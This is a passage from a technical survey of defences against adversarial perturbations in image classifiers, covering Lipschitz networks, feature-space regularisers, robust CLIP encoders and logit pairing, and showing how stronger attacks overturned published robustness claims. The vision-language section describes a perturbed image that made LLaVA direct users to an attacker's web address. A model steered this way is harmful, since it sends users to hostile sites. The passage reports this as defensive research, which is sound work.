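Extra data helps more than the newer design at the larger budgets. Generated images added 12 points to BRONet at 108/255, while LipNeXt's lead over BRONet with such images is 1.3 points. Making the network larger mostly improves accuracy on clean or slightly perturbed images. Without generated data, the larger LipNeXt gained 3.5 points of clean accuracy over the smaller one but lost 2.6 at 108/255, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The benefit of adding data is also limited. Brau and colleagues cite Prach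 and Lampert's finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

On ImageNet, a LipNeXt with two billion weights reached 41.2% certified accuracy at a budget of 36/255 and 57.0% clean accuracy, compared with 37.6% and 49.3% for BRONet. Hu and colleagues report this as a gain of 3%, but BRONet with generated images reached 40.7% certified and 52.3% clean accuracy with only 86 million weights. LipNeXt's advantage is clearer at a budget of 1, where a version trained for that budget had 22.4% certified and 41.0% clean accuracy, compared with 14.2% and 18.8% for LiResNet, an earlier network by Hu and others.

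The budget of 1 is usual in randomised smoothing, an alternative method that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the majority vote. Smoothing works with any network, but its guarantee holds only with high probability, and certifying one image takes thousands of forward passes.

### Loose bounds, lost capacity and the choice of norm

Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants can greatly overstate how much a network amplifies a change. For example, one layer might double the first coordinate and halve the second, and the next might do the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the bound is 4, but together they leave the input unchanged. In deep networks, this overestimate multiplies across layers. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) lists Lipschitz bounds between about 52,500 and 195,600 for 18-layer networks on ImageNet.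 Even with the lower bound, the certified radius for a logit gap of 10 is only 0.00013.

This complaint largely doesn't apply to orthogonal layers, because a layer that preserves every length has an exact constant. The bound for the whole network can still be somewhat loose, because of the activations and because one constant must cover all inputs, including those that look nothing like a photograph. For ordinary networks, a tighter bound would not help much. In the 56-layer network that Brau and colleagues plotted, the decision boundary is about 0.07 from the image, and no valid certificate can exceed that distance.

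Lost capacity is a more serious problem. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that Lipschitz networks often underfit even CIFAR-100, where their best clean accuracy without generated images is 57.4%. The constraint also rules out the standard attention layer of transformers. This layer multiplies parts of its input by one another, so no fixed constant limits how much it can amplify a change. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

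In theory, a Lipschitz constant of 1 need not exclude any useful decision rule, because scaling all the logits by the same positive factor does not change the decisions. Brau and colleagues cite proofs that two kinds of network can approximate every function with a Lipschitz constant of 1: networks that sort groups of hidden values, and residual networks with ReLU. Both proofs concern a single output, so they do not settle the case of many classes, and neither establishes how large the network must be or whether training will find the function.

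Training for a wide margin seems to reduce clean accuracy more than the constraint on the layers does. Both versions of the two-billion-weight LipNeXt have the same orthogonal layers, but clean accuracy on ImageNet was 57.0% when the network was trained for a budget of 36/255 and 41.0% when it was trained for a budget of 1. On CIFAR-10, larger networks and generated data brought clean accuracy back to 92.7%. On ImageNet, even at the small budget, it remains far below the 84.19% of the undefended Swin Transformer of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues.

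These ℓ2 certificates are most limited against an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget. On CIFAR-10, covering the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 would take an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, four times the largest in the table. A certificate at 108/255 covers changes of up to 1.95/255 in every input value. One at 36/255 covers only 0.65/255, which is less than the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

The theorem also applies to norms other than ℓ2. For an ℓ∞ attacker, the certified radius is the logit gap divided by 2Λ, where Λ measures the largest change in any logit per unit of ℓ∞ change at the input. The constant of a fully connected layer becomes the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. Orthogonality does not keep this sum small. In a layer with 1,024 inputs, a row of length 1 can have an absolute sum of 32, and ten such layers would make the product bound useless. Cisse and colleagues suggested rescaling each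 row so that its absolute sum is at most 1, but they did not test this. The average absolute weight in a row of 1,024 would then have to stay below 0.001, a much stricter limit than orthogonality imposes.

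## Constraining the hidden features

Limits on the layer weights apply to every possible input, and they cost the network capacity. A defender can instead constrain the hidden features, which are the values that a hidden layer computes for an image, and do so only for the training images and their perturbed copies. Write $h(x)$ for the features in the last hidden layer. The logit of class $k$ is $w_k^\top h(x)+b_k$, where $w_k$ and $b_k$ are the final layer's weights for that class. If a perturbation moves the features by $\Delta h$, the logit gap between the correct class $y$ and a rival $j$ changes by $(w_y-w_j)^\top\Delta h$, so it shrinks by at most

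$$\|w_y-w_j\|_2\,\|\Delta h\|_2 .$$

The predicted class does not change if the gap at the clean image exceeds this amount. Some defences are meant to widen the gap by pushing the classes apart in feature space, while others are meant to keep $\Delta h$ small.

### The prototype conformity loss

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, blamed adversarial examples on how close together ordinary networks place the features of different classes. Their remedy gives each class $k$ a prototype $\mu_k$, a point in feature space that training adjusts along with the weights. With $C$ classes, the prototype conformity loss for an image with features $f$ and label $y$ is

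$$L_{\mathrm{PC}}=\|f-\mu_y\|_2-\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j\ne y}\Big(\|f-\mu_j\|_2+\|\mu_y-\mu_j\|_2\Big).$$

The positive term pulls the features toward the prototype of their own class, while the negative terms push them away from the other prototypes and push the prototypes away from one another.

If the features of an image lie at distance 1 from their own prototype and 10 from every other, and the prototypes are 10 apart, the loss is 1 − (10 + 10) = −19. Doubling every distance lowers it to −38, so training can reduce the loss just by making the features larger. Mustafa and colleagues describe each class as having a fixed ball in feature space, but their formula includes no radius or other limit on the size of the features.

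On CIFAR-10 they used a 110-layer residual network and applied the loss after each of the last two groups of convolutional layers and at the fully connected layer just before the output. Each of these three depths has its own prototypes. At the earliest, a side branch averages the feature map over the image and converts it to 512 values. They trained the network for 200 epochs with cross-entropy alone, then for 300 with both losses. At test time the network classifies in the ordinary way, although choosing the class with the nearest prototype worked equally well.

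The argument for the loss concerns the set of features that an attacker can reach from an image,

$$P_\varepsilon(x)=\{h(x+\delta):\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\},$$

which Mustafa and colleagues call the adversarial polytope. An attacker's task is easier when the sets for images of different classes overlap. Let λ be the greatest distance from the centre of such a set to the edge of a convex region enclosing it. They propose that a margin of more than 2λ between the closest samples of different classes guarantees robustness.

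However, the loss controls only the margin and has no term for λ, which depends on how strongly the network amplifies a perturbation. With a margin of 10 and a λ of 8, for example, the sets can overlap. Tripling all the features raises the margin to 30 and λ to 24, so the sets can overlap exactly as before, but the loss in the example above falls from −19 to −57. The guarantee would require the margin to grow faster than the amplification, and the loss does not specifically reward this.

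The published results still looked strong. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, just under 8/255. For the black-box test, Mustafa and colleagues generated the adversarial examples using a separate 19-layer network.

| CIFAR-10 training | Clean (%) | White-box FGSM (%) | White-box PGD (%) | Black-box PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 90.80 | 21.4 | 0.01 | 29.1 |
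| Prototype loss | 90.45 | 67.7 | 27.2 | 76.4 |
| Prototype loss and FGSM training | 91.28 | 75.8 | 42.5 | 84.5 |
| Prototype loss and PGD training | 91.89 | 74.9 | 46.7 | 88.8 |

The prototype loss alone did not beat adversarial training. Under a PGD attack with a perturbation budget of 0.02, accuracy was 39.3% with the prototype loss and 48.5% with the adversarial training of Madry and others. The claim of a new record depended on combining the prototype loss with PGD training, which gave 58.5%.

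Some of the original results were odd. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, but in these experiments it raised it. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, the prototype loss with PGD training had 39.8% accuracy under PGD. Croce and Hein later measured 88.50% accuracy at that budget for the adversarially trained network of Madry and others, even under AutoAttack. Mustafa and colleagues compared their defence with Madry's on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST.

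Their PGD attack was also weak. It took ten steps, each one-tenth of the budget, so together they could move a pixel by at most the budget. From a random starting point, the attack often could not reach the far edge of the permitted region.

### What AutoAttack left of it

Croce and Hein tested a network trained with the prototype loss and measured 89.16% clean accuracy and 0.28% robust accuracy at 8/255. They list the published robust accuracy as 32.32%, which lies between the PGD results above for training without and with adversarial examples. It is unclear which kind of training this network had.

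| Attack on the prototype-loss network, 8/255 | Accuracy left (%) |
|---|---|
| Published evaluation | 32.32 |
| Self-adjusting PGD, cross-entropy | 8.16 |
| Self-adjusting PGD, difference of logits ratio | 1.13 |
| FAB | 0.71 |
| Square Attack | 33.91 |
| All four together | 0.28 |

Most of the fall in accuracy came from better optimisation. The attack that reduced accuracy to 8.16% maximised the same cross-entropy loss as an ordinary PGD attack, but it took 100 steps and adjusted their size as it went. Using a loss that ignores the scale of the logits lowered accuracy by another seven points. Inflated features could weaken a cross-entropy attack by saturating the probabilities, but that can explain only those seven points. The network's gradients did lead to adversarial examples, but ten small steps were too few to reach them.

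The usual checks for gradient masking had missed the problem. Mustafa and colleagues had shown that iterative attacks beat FGSM, that white-box attacks beat black-box ones, and that accuracy fell to zero as the budget grew. They had also tried an adaptive attack on the sum of the prototype loss and cross-entropy. This was the right objective, but the attack stopped too early and lowered the accuracy of the PGD-trained version only from 46.7% to 44.75%. Even in the re-evaluation, Square Attack did worse than the gradient attacks, so the defence never showed the clearest sign of masking.

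The more fundamental reason for the failure is that nothing limits λ. Separating the classes widely on clean images does not limit how far a perturbation can move the features, and at 8/255 a perturbation could evidently move them far enough on almost every image.

A related defence, proposed by Pang and others in 2020, had the same result. Its loss draws the features of each class towards a preset centre, far from the other centres. Without adversarial training, the network had a published robust accuracy of 31.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 0.00%. With adversarial training, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 43.48%. Madry and others reached 44.04% with adversarial training alone, though on a larger network. Separating the classes therefore seems to have added little to adversarial training.

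### Keeping clean and perturbed features together

Latent disparity regularisation acts on $\Delta h$ instead. It penalises the distance between the features of a clean image and those of its perturbed copy, so training needs an attack to make the copy. *Feature Prioritization and Regularization Improve Standard Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* (2018) describes a version for the last hidden layer. It adds the penalty

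$$\|h(x)-h(x')\|_2$$

to adversarial training, where $x'$ is the perturbed copy. Adversarial training alone tries only to put both images on the same side of the decision boundary, whereas the penalty also draws their features close together. By the inequality at the start of this section, a small distance limits how much of its lead the correct class can lose. The limit covers only the perturbations that the training attack finds, however, and a stronger attack may move the features further.

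Training can also lower the penalty without making the network more robust, by shrinking all the features by the same factor. This reduces the distance, but it reduces the logit gap too. Scaling each feature vector to a fixed length before comparing the vectors prevents this, but *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) identifies two further problems with the simple penalty.

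Penalising differences between the features of clean and perturbed images creates two problems. The first is that the gradient of the penalty conflicts with the gradient of the classification loss. A symmetrical penalty moves both feature vectors, so it can pull the clean image's features towards those of the perturbed image, which are presumably less useful for classification. The proposed method treats one vector as a fixed target during each update (a stop-gradient) and passes the other through a small additional network before comparing them. The second problem is with batch normalisation, which rescales each feature using its mean and spread across a batch. Clean and perturbed images have different statistics, and a mixture describes neither well, so the method uses separate normalisation layers for them. The same work found that matching features can ease the trade-off between clean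 and robust accuracy more than matching logits does.

*Latent Feature Relation Consistency for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) computes the similarity between every pair of feature vectors in a batch, once for the clean images and once for the perturbed ones, and penalises the difference between the two sets of similarities. This is looser than requiring each perturbed image to keep its original features, because the features can move as long as they keep their relations to one another. The constraint is not enough by itself, since a perturbation that rotated all the features together would preserve every angle between them but could carry them across the decision boundaries of the final layer. The classification loss on perturbed images has to prevent that.

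### Perturbing the hidden activations

A defender can also skip the perturbed image and add the perturbation directly to a hidden layer during training. Write $h_k$ for the activations of layer $k$. To first order, a perturbation of length $\varepsilon_k$ along the loss gradient at that layer raises the loss by

$$\varepsilon_k\,\|\nabla_{h_k}L\|_2 .$$

Training on such perturbations therefore resembles a gradient penalty at layer $k$, just as FGSM training resembles one at the input. *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation* (2021) derives an explicit regulariser by applying this reasoning to perturbations at several layers at once, including how a perturbation at one layer accumulates in the next.

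*Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training* (Sankaranarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2018) perturbs hidden activations mainly to improve accuracy on clean images. The method stores the sign of the loss gradient at each convolutional block for one batch of images and adds it to the activations of the next batch. It scales the perturbation at each layer by the range of the gradients there. Backpropagation already computes these gradients, so the method adds almost no computation.

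It is surprising that gradients from other images work at all. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues argue that these gradients push an image's features towards a wrong class, because successive batches rarely have the same classes in the same positions. That explanation is incomplete, since a gradient that raises another image's loss points away from the other image's class. But on an undefended network, applying gradients from other images at all layers with strength 0.1 cut accuracy from 92.4% to 21.72%, while FGSM at the input cut it to 41.58%. The gradients from other images had almost no effect when applied to the input alone.

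Training with these perturbations raised the clean accuracy of a 56-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 from 91.53% to 94.1%, and that of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on ImageNet from 56.1% to 59.2%. The effect on robustness was mixed. Under FGSM at 0.02, a network trained with layerwise perturbations had 87.95% accuracy, compared with 86.4% after FGSM training at the input, but at 0.1 it had 68.37%, compared with 77.1%. The test was mild, since an undefended network still had 34.7% accuracy at 0.1, and Sankaranarayanan and colleagues reported no results for iterative attacks.

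Adversarial noise propagation, the method of Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation*, computes the perturbations from the current images instead. Let $r_m$ be the noise added at layer $m$, and $r$ the noise at all layers together. Training solves

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_r\;L(\theta,x,y;r)-\eta\|r\|_p\Big],$$

where η discourages large noise. The method passes each batch forwards and backwards through the network $k$ times. Every backward pass yields the gradient $g_m$ at each layer, which updates the noise as well as the weights:

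$$r_m\leftarrow(1-\eta)\,r_m+\frac{\varepsilon}{k}\,\frac{g_m}{\|g_m\|_p}.$$

The next forward pass adds this noise just before the activation function. The images themselves stay clean.

| CIFAR-10, 16-layer VGG network | Clean (%) | PGD, 8/255 (%) | Five-step attack, 8/255 (%) | Carlini–Wagner (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 92.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 8.2 |
| PGD adversarial training | 83.1 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 42.4 |
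| Adversarial noise propagation | 91.7 | 28.9 | 43.5 | 48.1 |

On CIFAR-10, noise propagation was less accurate under PGD than adversarial training, by 12.5 points on the VGG network and 12 points on an 18-layer residual network. These results do not support Liu and colleagues' claim of "a significant advantage" in white-box tests, and they concede a slight weakness under PGD only on ImageNet. An attacker can choose the most effective attack, so the relevant accuracy for the VGG network is 28.9%. Noise propagation keeps clean accuracy nearly intact and helps against image corruption such as noise and blur. With the undefended network's average error on corrupted images set to 100, noise propagation reduced it to 75.7, while PGD training reduced it only to 98.1.

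The evidence for perturbing hidden features is stronger when the method is added to adversarial training. Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, attacked the hidden layers of adversarially trained networks and found them still highly vulnerable. Their latent adversarial training also makes those layers more robust, and they report gains of about 4–6% in robust accuracy and 1% in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

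Much of this seems to hold under stronger attacks. Croce and Hein measured 49.12% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, down from a published 53.04%. Adversarial training by Madry and others reached 44.04% with the same architecture. But an adversarially trained 50-layer residual network from a public software library reached 49.25% in the same evaluation without a hidden-layer term, so better training settings may explain part of the five-point gain.

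### Which depth to constrain

Researchers have disagreed about which layers to perturb since the earliest work on the subject. Szegedy and others reported that adversarial perturbations regularise best when applied to the hidden layers. Goodfellow and colleagues usually preferred to perturb the input, because they found that the activations of unbounded hidden units grow very large in response to added noise, so that the noise no longer matters. Rotating the hidden activations instead of adding to them avoids this problem. Their best results with hidden perturbations never involved the last hidden layer. Only a single linear layer and its output function come after it, and such a simple function is likely to underfit when it has to resist the perturbation.

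Later experiments gave mixed results on whether regularising early or deep layers helps more. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found that perturbing only the earliest layers of a VGG network raised clean accuracy from 89.4% to 89.5%, while perturbing the deep layers as well raised it to 91.3%. Liu and colleagues obtained their most robust VGG network by perturbing only the first four layers, and found that perturbing a single layer helped less the deeper that layer was. Mustafa and colleagues applied the prototype loss at different depths and measured accuracy under PGD of 0.01% after the first layer, 13.56% at the last hidden layer and 27.23% at the three deepest positions together.

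These experiments used different measures. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues compared clean accuracy, Liu and colleagues used FGSM, and Mustafa and colleagues used a weak version of PGD on a defence that later failed. None of the rankings shows which depth gives the most robustness against a strong attack.

The depths also suit different constraints. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_xL=J_k^\top\,\nabla_{h_k}L,$$

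where $J_k$ is the Jacobian of the layers up to $k$. Perturbing layer $k$ trains the later layers to keep $\nabla_{h_k}L$ small, but it does not constrain $J_k$. If $k$ is deep, many layers can still amplify a change in the pixels before it reaches the protected part of the network. This favours shallow layers for perturbations, as Liu and colleagues found. Separating classes is a different task, because early layers detect edges and simple shapes that many classes share. Applying the prototype loss after the first layer reduced clean accuracy to 74.30%.

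Khalooei, Homayounpour and Amirmazlaghani (2022), in *Layer-wise Regularized Adversarial Training using Layers Sustainability Analysis framework*, proposed to measure each layer's sensitivity instead of choosing the depth in advance. They train a network in the ordinary way, attack it with PGD, and compute for each layer $l$ the relative change in its activations,

$$\frac{\|h_l(x)-h_l(x')\|_F}{\|h_l(x)\|_F}.$$

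Layer Sustainability Analysis marks a layer as vulnerable if this value exceeds the average over all layers by more than a chosen number of standard deviations. Adversarial training then continues with this value added as a penalty at the vulnerable layers, with a separate weight for each layer. The value is relative, so rescaling a layer's activations does not change it.

On a toy problem with two input values, the penalty's effect depended on the layer. FGSM training alone had an average accuracy of 81.0% over six perturbation budgets. Adding the penalty at the layer that the analysis selected raised this to 83.1%, while adding it at the first layer lowered it to 79.4%. On CIFAR-10, Khalooei and colleagues combined the penalty with training on a self-adjusting PGD attack and tested the networks with FGSM.

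| CIFAR-10 network | Penalty | Clean (%) | FGSM, 0.03 (%) | FGSM, 0.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | No | 83.68 | 72.21 | 41.45 |
| VGG-19 | Yes | 83.55 | 73.35 | 46.01 |
| WideResNet | No | 82.60 | 47.11 | 40.01 |
| WideResNet | Yes | 81.81 | 48.17 | 42.65 |

Khalooei and colleagues report gains of 8.52% and 7.55%, but these figures are sums over five columns of accuracy, including the clean one. The average gain is 1.7 points for VGG-19 and 1.5 for the WideResNet. Even these averages are uncertain, because FGSM is too weak an attack to measure robustness reliably. An undefended VGG-19 still had 22.29% accuracy under FGSM with a budget of 0.2 (51/255), more than six times the usual one.

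The selection rule also has weaknesses. A large relative change in the activations may be harmless if later layers are insensitive to its direction, while a small change along $w_j-w_y$ may be enough to alter the prediction. The rule also measures sensitivity in an ordinarily trained network, and the most sensitive layers may be different after adversarial training. For VGG-19, the paper names layer 0 as the most vulnerable in one passage and layer 1 in another.

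### Robust encoders for vision-language models

Feature matching has found a more natural use in models whose output is the features themselves. CLIP, which Radford and others trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, has an image encoder and a text encoder that map their inputs to vectors, called embeddings, in a shared space. It can classify an image without further training by comparing the image's embedding with those of phrases such as "A photo of a dog" and choosing the most similar. Vision-language models such as LLaVA and OpenFlamingo pass the output of CLIP's image encoder to a language model, which describes the image or answers questions about it. They leave the encoder unchanged, so they inherit its weakness to adversarial perturbations.

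TeCoA, an earlier defence by Mao and others, adversarially trains the image encoder to classify ImageNet images while keeping the embeddings of the class names fixed. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust CLIP* that this can distort the embeddings of images outside ImageNet's classes. TeCoA also compares image and text embeddings by their cosine, which does not depend on their lengths, so training can change the length of an image embedding arbitrarily. LLaVA and similar models, however, use the image embeddings without normalising their length.

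Their own method, FARE, needs no labels and no text. Write $\phi_0$ for the original image encoder, which stays frozen, and $\phi$ for the copy that training adjusts. The objective is

$$\min_\phi\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\phi(z)-\phi_0(x_i)\big\|_2^2 .$$

The method uses ten PGD steps to search for the perturbed image $z$ whose embedding is furthest from the original encoder's embedding of the clean image, then trains the new encoder to bring the perturbed embedding closer to that target. Because the target is fixed, this avoids two problems with latent disparity regularisation, in which the embeddings can all shrink together and the clean embedding can drift towards the perturbed one. If the loss is small, the new encoder also gives nearly the same output as the original on clean images, so it can replace the original without retraining the language model. Schlarmann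 and colleagues trained for two epochs on ImageNet, using about 0.2% of the compute originally used to train CLIP.

They also prove a bound on how far the cosine with any text embedding $\psi(t)$ can change:

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_0(x),\psi(t))\big|\;\le\;\frac{2\,\|\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\|_2}{\max\big(\|\phi(x)\|_2,\|\phi_0(x)\|_2\big)} .$$

They use the inequality to explain why accuracy on clean images is preserved, but it holds for any two image embeddings, including that of a perturbed image. Let ρ be the largest distance that an attacker can create between $\phi(z)$ and $\phi_0(x)$. Each cosine then changes by at most $2\rho/\|\phi_0(x)\|_2$, so the prediction cannot change if the best text's cosine exceeds the runner-up's by more than twice that amount. With an original embedding of length 10 and a ρ of 0.5, the lead would have to exceed 0.2. The prototype loss does not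 limit movement in this way. However, this limit is not a certificate, because PGD may underestimate ρ.

The following table gives results for LLaVA with different image encoders. The numbers after FARE and TeCoA are the training budgets. COCO scores measure how well the model's captions for everyday photographs agree with captions that people wrote, and can exceed 100. VQAv2 scores measure accuracy on questions about images.

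| LLaVA's image encoder | COCO clean | COCO 2/255 | COCO 4/255 | VQAv2 clean (%) | VQAv2 2/255 (%) | VQAv2 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 66.9 | 33.8 | 21.8 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 34.9 | 23.0 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 41.0 | 31.7 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 40.7 | 30.5 |

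FARE's clearest advantage over TeCoA is on clean images, where it keeps much more of LLaVA's original performance. Its lead is smaller under attack, and TeCoA was slightly ahead on VQAv2 when both encoders were trained at 4/255. With OpenFlamingo, FARE averaged 11.9 and TeCoA 13.3 across two captioning and two question-answering tasks when encoders trained at 2/255 were attacked at 4/255.

The attacks in these tests were reasonably strong. Schlarmann and colleagues ran 100 steps of self-adjusting PGD against each of several correct captions or answers in turn, then repeated the attack at higher numerical precision on the images where it had failed. For question answering, they added attacks aimed at a particular wrong answer. The protection is far from complete, since even the best encoder in the table loses more than half of its captioning score at 4/255.

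FARE protected LLaVA better against attackers who want to dictate its output. When an image of a busy street was perturbed by 4/255, LLaVA with the original encoder told the user to visit a web address chosen by the attacker, while LLaVA with a FARE encoder trained at 4/255 described the street correctly. Schlarmann and colleagues report that the encoders trained at 4/255 fully resisted such targeted attacks, but those trained at 2/255 did not. Even with the more resistant encoders, an attacker limited to 4/255 can still spoil many of LLaVA's answers.

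## Matching the outputs for clean and perturbed inputs

FARE trains an image encoder to give a perturbed image roughly the same embedding as the clean one. The same comparison can be made at a classifier's output, where no later layer can amplify the difference. Let $\Delta z$ again be the change in the logits, here between a clean image $x$ and its perturbed copy $x'$. The logit gap shrinks by at most $\sqrt2\,\|\Delta z\|_2$, by the inequality behind the Lipschitz certificates. If the gap is 4 and the logits move by a distance of 1, at least 2.59 of the gap remains.

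Adversarial logit pairing penalises the squared distance between the logits for clean and perturbed inputs, while TRADES penalises the divergence between their output probabilities. Attackers cut the accuracy of a logit-pairing network to below 1% within months of its publication. TRADES lost only a few points of accuracy under AutoAttack and became a standard baseline.

### Adversarial logit pairing

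Adversarial training teaches a network to give an image and its perturbed copy the same label, but it contains no signal that the copy resembles that image more than any other image of the class. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added this signal as a penalty:

$$J+\lambda\,\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\|z(x_i)-z(x_i')\big\|_2^2 .$$

Here $J$ is the usual classification loss on a batch of $m$ clean images and their $m$ PGD-perturbed copies, and λ is the weight of the penalty. $J$ includes the clean images because training on both preserved clean accuracy better than training on perturbed copies alone.

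A variant called clean logit pairing needs no attack. It pairs each clean image with another clean image chosen at random, usually from a different class:

$$J_{\text{clean}}+\lambda\,\frac2m\sum_{i=1}^{m/2}\big\|z(x_i)-z(x_{i+m/2})\big\|_2^2 .$$

Kannan and colleagues included clean pairing as a control, to separate the effect of the penalty from that of the perturbed copies. On colour photographs of house numbers, at a perturbation budget of 12/255, it had 39.1% accuracy under PGD, compared with 44.4% for adversarial training, although there is no obvious reason why making the logits for a 3 resemble those for an 8 should help against an attacker. They suspected that clean pairing worked by keeping the logits small. Penalising the size of the logits directly, which they called logit squeezing, did slightly better on MNIST. The best results with clean pairing relied on adding random noise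 to the training images.

The full method improved on adversarial training by 3.2 points on MNIST and 2.5 points on the house numbers. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 16/255, Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy with logit pairing, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training alone and 1.5% for the best earlier defence. Training took about six days on 53 graphics cards.

The ImageNet test was lenient in two ways. First, each attack aimed for one wrong class, either a random one or the one to which the network gave the lowest probability. Kannan and colleagues chose targeted attacks because an untargeted attack on ImageNet may only turn one breed of dog into a similar one. But untargeted attacks are harder to defend against, because the defence must prevent every misclassification. Second, the attacks took at most ten steps of at most 2/255 each. The perturbation to each pixel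 value could lie anywhere between −16/255 and 16/255, so an attack that started at a random point could not always reach the far edge of this range.

### Longer attacks on the ImageNet network

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked an ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues released. Raising the number of PGD steps in the released test code from 20 to 100 reduced accuracy significantly. They then wrote their own version of PGD and ran it until it converged or reached 1,000 steps, with a random target class for each image.

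With perturbations of up to 16/255, this attack made the network output the target class for 98.6% of the images, and the network classified only 0.6% correctly. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%. Logit pairing therefore gave this network almost no robustness at the perturbation size for which its designers had claimed robustness.

Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss around individual test images, varying each image along the sign of the loss gradient and along a random pattern of +1 and −1. Around some images, the loss surface was bumpier than an undefended network's, and the loss was lower close to the image. The gradients still led PGD to an adversarial example, but it needed more steps to leave this region, which explains why a ten-step attack could be so misleading.

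Engstrom and colleagues sent their result to Kannan and colleagues, who accepted it but replied that the figures in their own paper came from different, unreleased networks. The 0.6% is therefore not a direct correction of the 27.9%. The released network also differed from the method that Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) reports that the released network was trained with the classification loss on clean images only, and that the perturbed copies were used only in the pairing penalty.

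### A search over attack settings

Mosbach and colleagues tested the whole family of methods by training networks with each kind of logit penalty, with and without adversarial training. For each network, they searched over PGD's step size and number of steps. They then repeated the attack from many random starting points and counted an image as broken if any run succeeded. The perturbation budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255, twice the usual value, on CIFAR-10. Each result is the accuracy on 1,000 test images.

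| Training | MNIST, default PGD (%) | MNIST, strongest PGD (%) | CIFAR-10, default PGD (%) | CIFAR-10, strongest PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6 | 5.0 | 27.0 | 1.7 |
| Adversarial pairing, labels on clean images only | 96.0 | 88.9 | 23.6 | 10.7 |
| Adversarial training, half clean images | 95.6 | 88.2 | 18.6 | 7.3 |
| The same with adversarial pairing | 97.2 | 89.9 | 21.8 | 10.5 |
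| Adversarial training, perturbed images only | 95.2 | 88.0 | 16.0 | 6.7 |
| The same with adversarial pairing | 96.6 | 85.7 | 19.0 | 6.4 |

The default attack on MNIST was a single run of 40 small steps. The strongest used 10,000 runs of 200 steps, with each step about twenty times as large. On CIFAR-10, the strongest attack used 100 runs of 400 steps.

Clean pairing and squeezing failed almost completely. For the squeezed MNIST network, using more and larger PGD steps reduced accuracy from 70.6% to 39.0%, and random restarts caused the rest of the drop. For some images, only a small fraction of the 10,000 starting points led to an adversarial example, because the loss surface had many local peaks where PGD could stop. A single run of SPSA, which estimates the gradient from loss values instead of computing it, left accuracy at 54.1%. A researcher who relied on SPSA to check for gradient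 masking would therefore still have greatly overestimated the network's robustness.

Adversarial pairing was the only logit penalty to keep substantial accuracy under the strongest attack. When Mosbach and colleagues added it to adversarial training on half clean and half perturbed images, accuracy rose by 1.7 points on MNIST and 3.2 points on CIFAR-10. When they added it to training on perturbed images only, accuracy fell by 2.3 points on MNIST and 0.3 points on CIFAR-10. They cautioned that the gains might reflect real robustness or only a distorted loss surface that even 10,000 restarts had not fully overcome.

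The CIFAR-10 gains are also hard to generalise because the networks were weak. The best one trained adversarially without pairing had 7.3% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 16/255, whereas Andriushchenko and Flammarion reached 33.24% at the same budget with ten-step adversarial training. The penalty may add less to a network with a better architecture and training recipe.

On Tiny ImageNet, Mosbach and colleagues reduced the accuracy of another network released by Kannan and colleagues from 31.8% to 3.6%. They also trained their own networks on attacks aimed at the least likely class. When half the training images were clean, pairing raised accuracy under attack from 9.4% to 13.5%. When all were perturbed, pairing raised it from 16.3% to 16.5% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 41.2% to 37.0%. When the classification loss used only clean images, accuracy under attack with pairing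 was 0.8%.

Pairing has an effect that doesn't depend on comparing an image with its copy. Its penalty, like the Jacobian penalty, falls when training shrinks all the logits, and the classification loss only partly resists this. On CIFAR-10, Summers and Dinneen (2019) found in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* that pairing reduced the variance of the logits from 8.31 to 4.02. Adding logit squeezing to ordinary adversarial training instead gave slightly more than half of the gain from pairing, while adding it on top of pairing reduced robust accuracy. However, they measured robustness with ten-step PGD, and Mosbach's results show how much squeezing can make a short attack overstate robustness.

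### TRADES and the two kinds of robust error

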